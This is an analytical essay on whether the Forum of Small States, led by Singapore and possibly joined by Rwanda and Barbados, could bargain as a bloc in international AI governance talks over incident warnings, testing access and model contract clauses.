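### Why members might follow Singapore

Singapore can talk to both the United States and China, and very few other Forum members could arrange as much contact with both in a week. It signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States on a Sunday. That Wednesday, IMDA officials met their counterparts at China's internet regulator in Beijing and discussed AI governance standards, safety risks and international cooperation, according to the regulator's notice. Wong met Xi Jinping that Friday. Two days later he received a Chinese vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, in Singapore and again asked for closer cooperation on AI, as 蕭 reported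 in *丁薛祥訪新加坡晤黃循財 稱中方願深化AI等領域互利合作*.

IMDA also runs Digital FOSS, so the officials who discuss AI safety with Beijing could tell other small states what the Chinese side might accept. Singapore also holds a regular Cyber Dialogue with the United States. In April 2025 it hosted a conference on AI safety for more than a hundred scientists, including some from China and the United States. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said it was no longer easy for the two countries to hold such meetings between themselves, and that hosting them was "a role that small, neutral countries like Singapore can play", The Straits Times reported.

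Singapore also has useful experience, having chaired the Forum for 34 years and recently led the UN's talks on information security to an agreement. It has diplomats who can draft a text and a public body that tests AI models. No other member seems likely to organise a common position if Singapore doesn't.

### Why they might not

Singapore's economic plans differ from those of most members. Tan said in September that the country should become exceptionally good at turning AI into economic and social value, and compared this with its rise as a financial centre. Companies would come to Singapore to test products with demanding customers. This strategy needs good relations with American and Chinese companies and a steady supply of chips. A poorer member might want cheap access, money for training and compensation for damage, and would have little to lose by demanding them loudly.

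Singapore's proposals could still help poorer states. Everyone would benefit from common tests and incident reports, and Singapore, as a rich hub full of banks and data centres, would be an obvious target for an attack. The difficulty would be agreeing on what to give up. If the United States offered incident warnings in return for dropping a demand for shared computing power, Singapore might accept at once, while Laos might want to keep the demand.

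Singapore would also probably rather chair the talks than speak for a bloc in them. Its diplomats have had their greatest successes as chairs. A chair has to be acceptable to all sides, and speaking for a bloc that was pressing the United States and China would make Singapore a weaker candidate. Small states might gain more from an experienced chair who understands their problems than from one more advocate, but they would then need someone else to argue for them.

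Singapore would also have limited time to lead the Forum. It will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to work on cross-border data flows, smaller firms and aligning the region's approaches to AI governance (Goh 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). ASEAN's meetings will occupy many of the ministers and officials the Forum would need.

The most serious objection is that leading a negotiation could damage the Forum itself. Belarus and Estonia can both attend its meetings because attending doesn't commit them to anything. A formal position on AI would force some members to object in public, and governments might then treat invitations from Singapore as political. That would make the Forum less useful for elections and briefings, which small missions rely on now.

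Singapore can probably manage this risk, since no government seems to have left the Forum over the Small States Group's joint statements. A voluntary AI group would probably do the Forum as little harm, provided it didn't claim to speak for all 108 members.

### Where Rwanda stands

Rwanda did not sign the Call at its launch. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, but The Independent Singapore doesn't name them, so Rwanda may have joined since. Rwanda is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members or the summer's lists of Pax Silica members.

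Rwanda's record is mostly about using AI and attracting partners. Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the country approved a National AI Agency, its first institution devoted entirely to AI. Kigali hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists the resulting declaration among multilateral initiatives. Some years earlier, Rwanda and the other members of the Saudi-based Digital Cooperation Organization had signed a declaration on using AI for the benefit of people and nations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*.

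Rwanda doesn't seem to have published a position on compulsory testing or capability thresholds. It has a practical reason to be careful, since OpenAI is helping to pay for AI tools in its clinics, but it may also not have decided.

Rwanda would still be a useful partner in leading an AI group. It is poor, African and unusually well prepared on AI, so other poor countries would have less reason to suspect that Singapore was speaking only for the rich. But it is a difficult choice for spokesperson, because some African governments would hesitate to let it speak for them while the conflict in eastern Congo continues. The Security Council called on Rwanda's army to leave the area in February 2025.

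### From forum to bloc

The Forum would need four things before it could negotiate: a mandate, a short text, people who understand the technology, and someone to speak.

A mandate is hard to get because the Forum has no way of taking decisions. Singapore could use a silence procedure, which is common at the UN. The chair circulates a proposal, and it passes unless a member objects before a deadline. But any one of the 108 governments could block it. The EU's treaties also oblige the Forum's 17 EU members to coordinate at international conferences and uphold the EU's positions, so they could support a small-state text only where it agreed with those positions.

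An open invitation would work better. Singapore and two or three partners from other regions could ask members to join a group on AI that would speak only for those who join. Judging by the Small States Group, forty to sixty might join. The UN's second Global Dialogue, in 2027, would be a natural deadline.

The text should fit on a page and cover only the few demands members could most easily share. Its main demand might be that a government that learns of a serious AI incident on its territory has 24 hours to warn every state the incident may affect. Members could then support Wong's pilot on condition that some of its places go to countries without testing institutes.

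The group would also need a few specialists to check proposals during negotiations and send each mission a short note on what to support and why. Six people at about $250,000 each, including travel and overheads, would cost $1.5 million a year, or $30,000 for each of fifty members, and richer members could pay the poorer ones' share. The specialists should probably work in New York and answer to several governments, because members might not trust advice that came only from Singapore.

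Finally, members would have to agree on a spokesperson and on what that person could concede. For example, the spokesperson might be free to accept 72 hours in place of 24, but not a warning system that excludes countries without testing institutes. Barbados would be a good choice to provide the spokesperson. It helped to found the Forum, hosted the UN's AI safety summit in November and was in neither rival coalition over the summer. The Forum could change its spokesperson every year, as the Group of 77 does with its chair, so that no one country's interests dominate.

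A few governments could assemble the staff and write the text in a few months if they wanted to. The mandate would take longer, and members might withdraw their support once they saw what the United States or China thought of the text.

### What the Forum could do now

The Forum could do several useful things without a mandate. The easiest is to hold briefings. Singapore could invite members of the UN's Scientific Panel to explain each new report, and invite officials from testing institutes and frontier companies to answer questions. It could also tell members what the Call's expert groups and the incident-reporting pilot are doing, since a government that hasn't signed the Call has no obvious way to follow that work.

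Digital FOSS could also write model clauses for contracts with AI suppliers. These might require a company to warn of incidents, give notice of model changes, and return a government's data when the contract ends. Members could copy the clauses they liked without signing any agreement among themselves. The clauses would make a good core for a second edition of the Playbook, and Rwanda's new agency could try them out.

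This would fit an idea from Teo Chee Hean, chairman of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. In October he argued that "polylateral" arrangements could support cooperation on AI guardrails as cooperation among states weakens, according to CNA's *Small countries need more cooperation with companies, NGOs in fractured world* (2026). Companies must agree to contract clauses, so they should have a chance to comment on the drafts. Governments should write the final versions, since suppliers would gladly remove the most useful parts.

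The Forum's most familiar role is backing candidates. Its members could support people from small states for the Scientific Panel, for the posts that run the Global Dialogue, and above all for the chair of any committee that negotiates a frontier institution. They could do this by trading votes, without having to agree on AI.

These roles would not get Fiji a warning from Washington. A bloc might get one, if the United States wanted the bloc's support for something else. But briefings would train officials and clauses would provide tested wording, and a later negotiating group would need both. The Forum would lose little if that group never formed.

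### Would other groups bargain better?

Most Forum members already belong to groups that negotiate for a living, and some of those have more weight.

| Group | What it could bargain for best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Call | Testing, shared standards, an institution | Few poor members at the launch |
| Group of 77 and China | Access, training, money | Unlikely to press China |
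| African countries | Access, and opening formal talks | Few have people who can evaluate models |
| ASEAN | Common practice in the region | Members split between WAICO and Pax Silica |
| Caribbean countries | Warnings, liability, joint purchasing | Small markets and missions |

The Call's signatories are in the best position to bargain over testing. They have a text and experts who are due to start work, and some of them, such as Germany and Canada, have the staff to judge a technical proposal. But they are unlikely to put access or funding first, because most of them can pay for access without help.

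The Group of 77 is better placed to demand access and funding, because it has more than 130 members and long experience of agreeing common positions. But it would struggle to ask anything of China on frontier AI, and its members don't always vote together on AI. They split in November's vote on the Russian draft. A detailed request for incident warnings could also be dropped early in negotiations over funding.

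Regional groups are smaller and often more practical. African countries have 54 votes at the UN and have already got talks started on tax. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Caribbean governments know each other well and have experience with joint purchasing. Singapore can use its year as ASEAN chair to propose common incident reporting to members of both coalitions.

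The Forum would probably bargain less well than these groups, but its members sit in all of them. A team working for interested members could write one paragraph on warnings and another on model changes. Zambia could take them to the African countries, Barbados to the Caribbean, Estonia to the EU, and Singapore to ASEAN and the Call's experts. Each group would keep its own position and spokesperson. If the same paragraph appeared in three or four groups' proposals, the chair would have a good reason to put it in the first draft.

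This method would respect the Forum's rule against common negotiating positions. It depends on each diplomat defending the paragraph even when a larger ally offers something in exchange for dropping it. Members of the Alliance of Small Island States have done this on climate because they care about it more than almost anything else. Few governments care that much about AI incident reports yet, though a serious attack on a small country's hospital or port would probably change that quickly.
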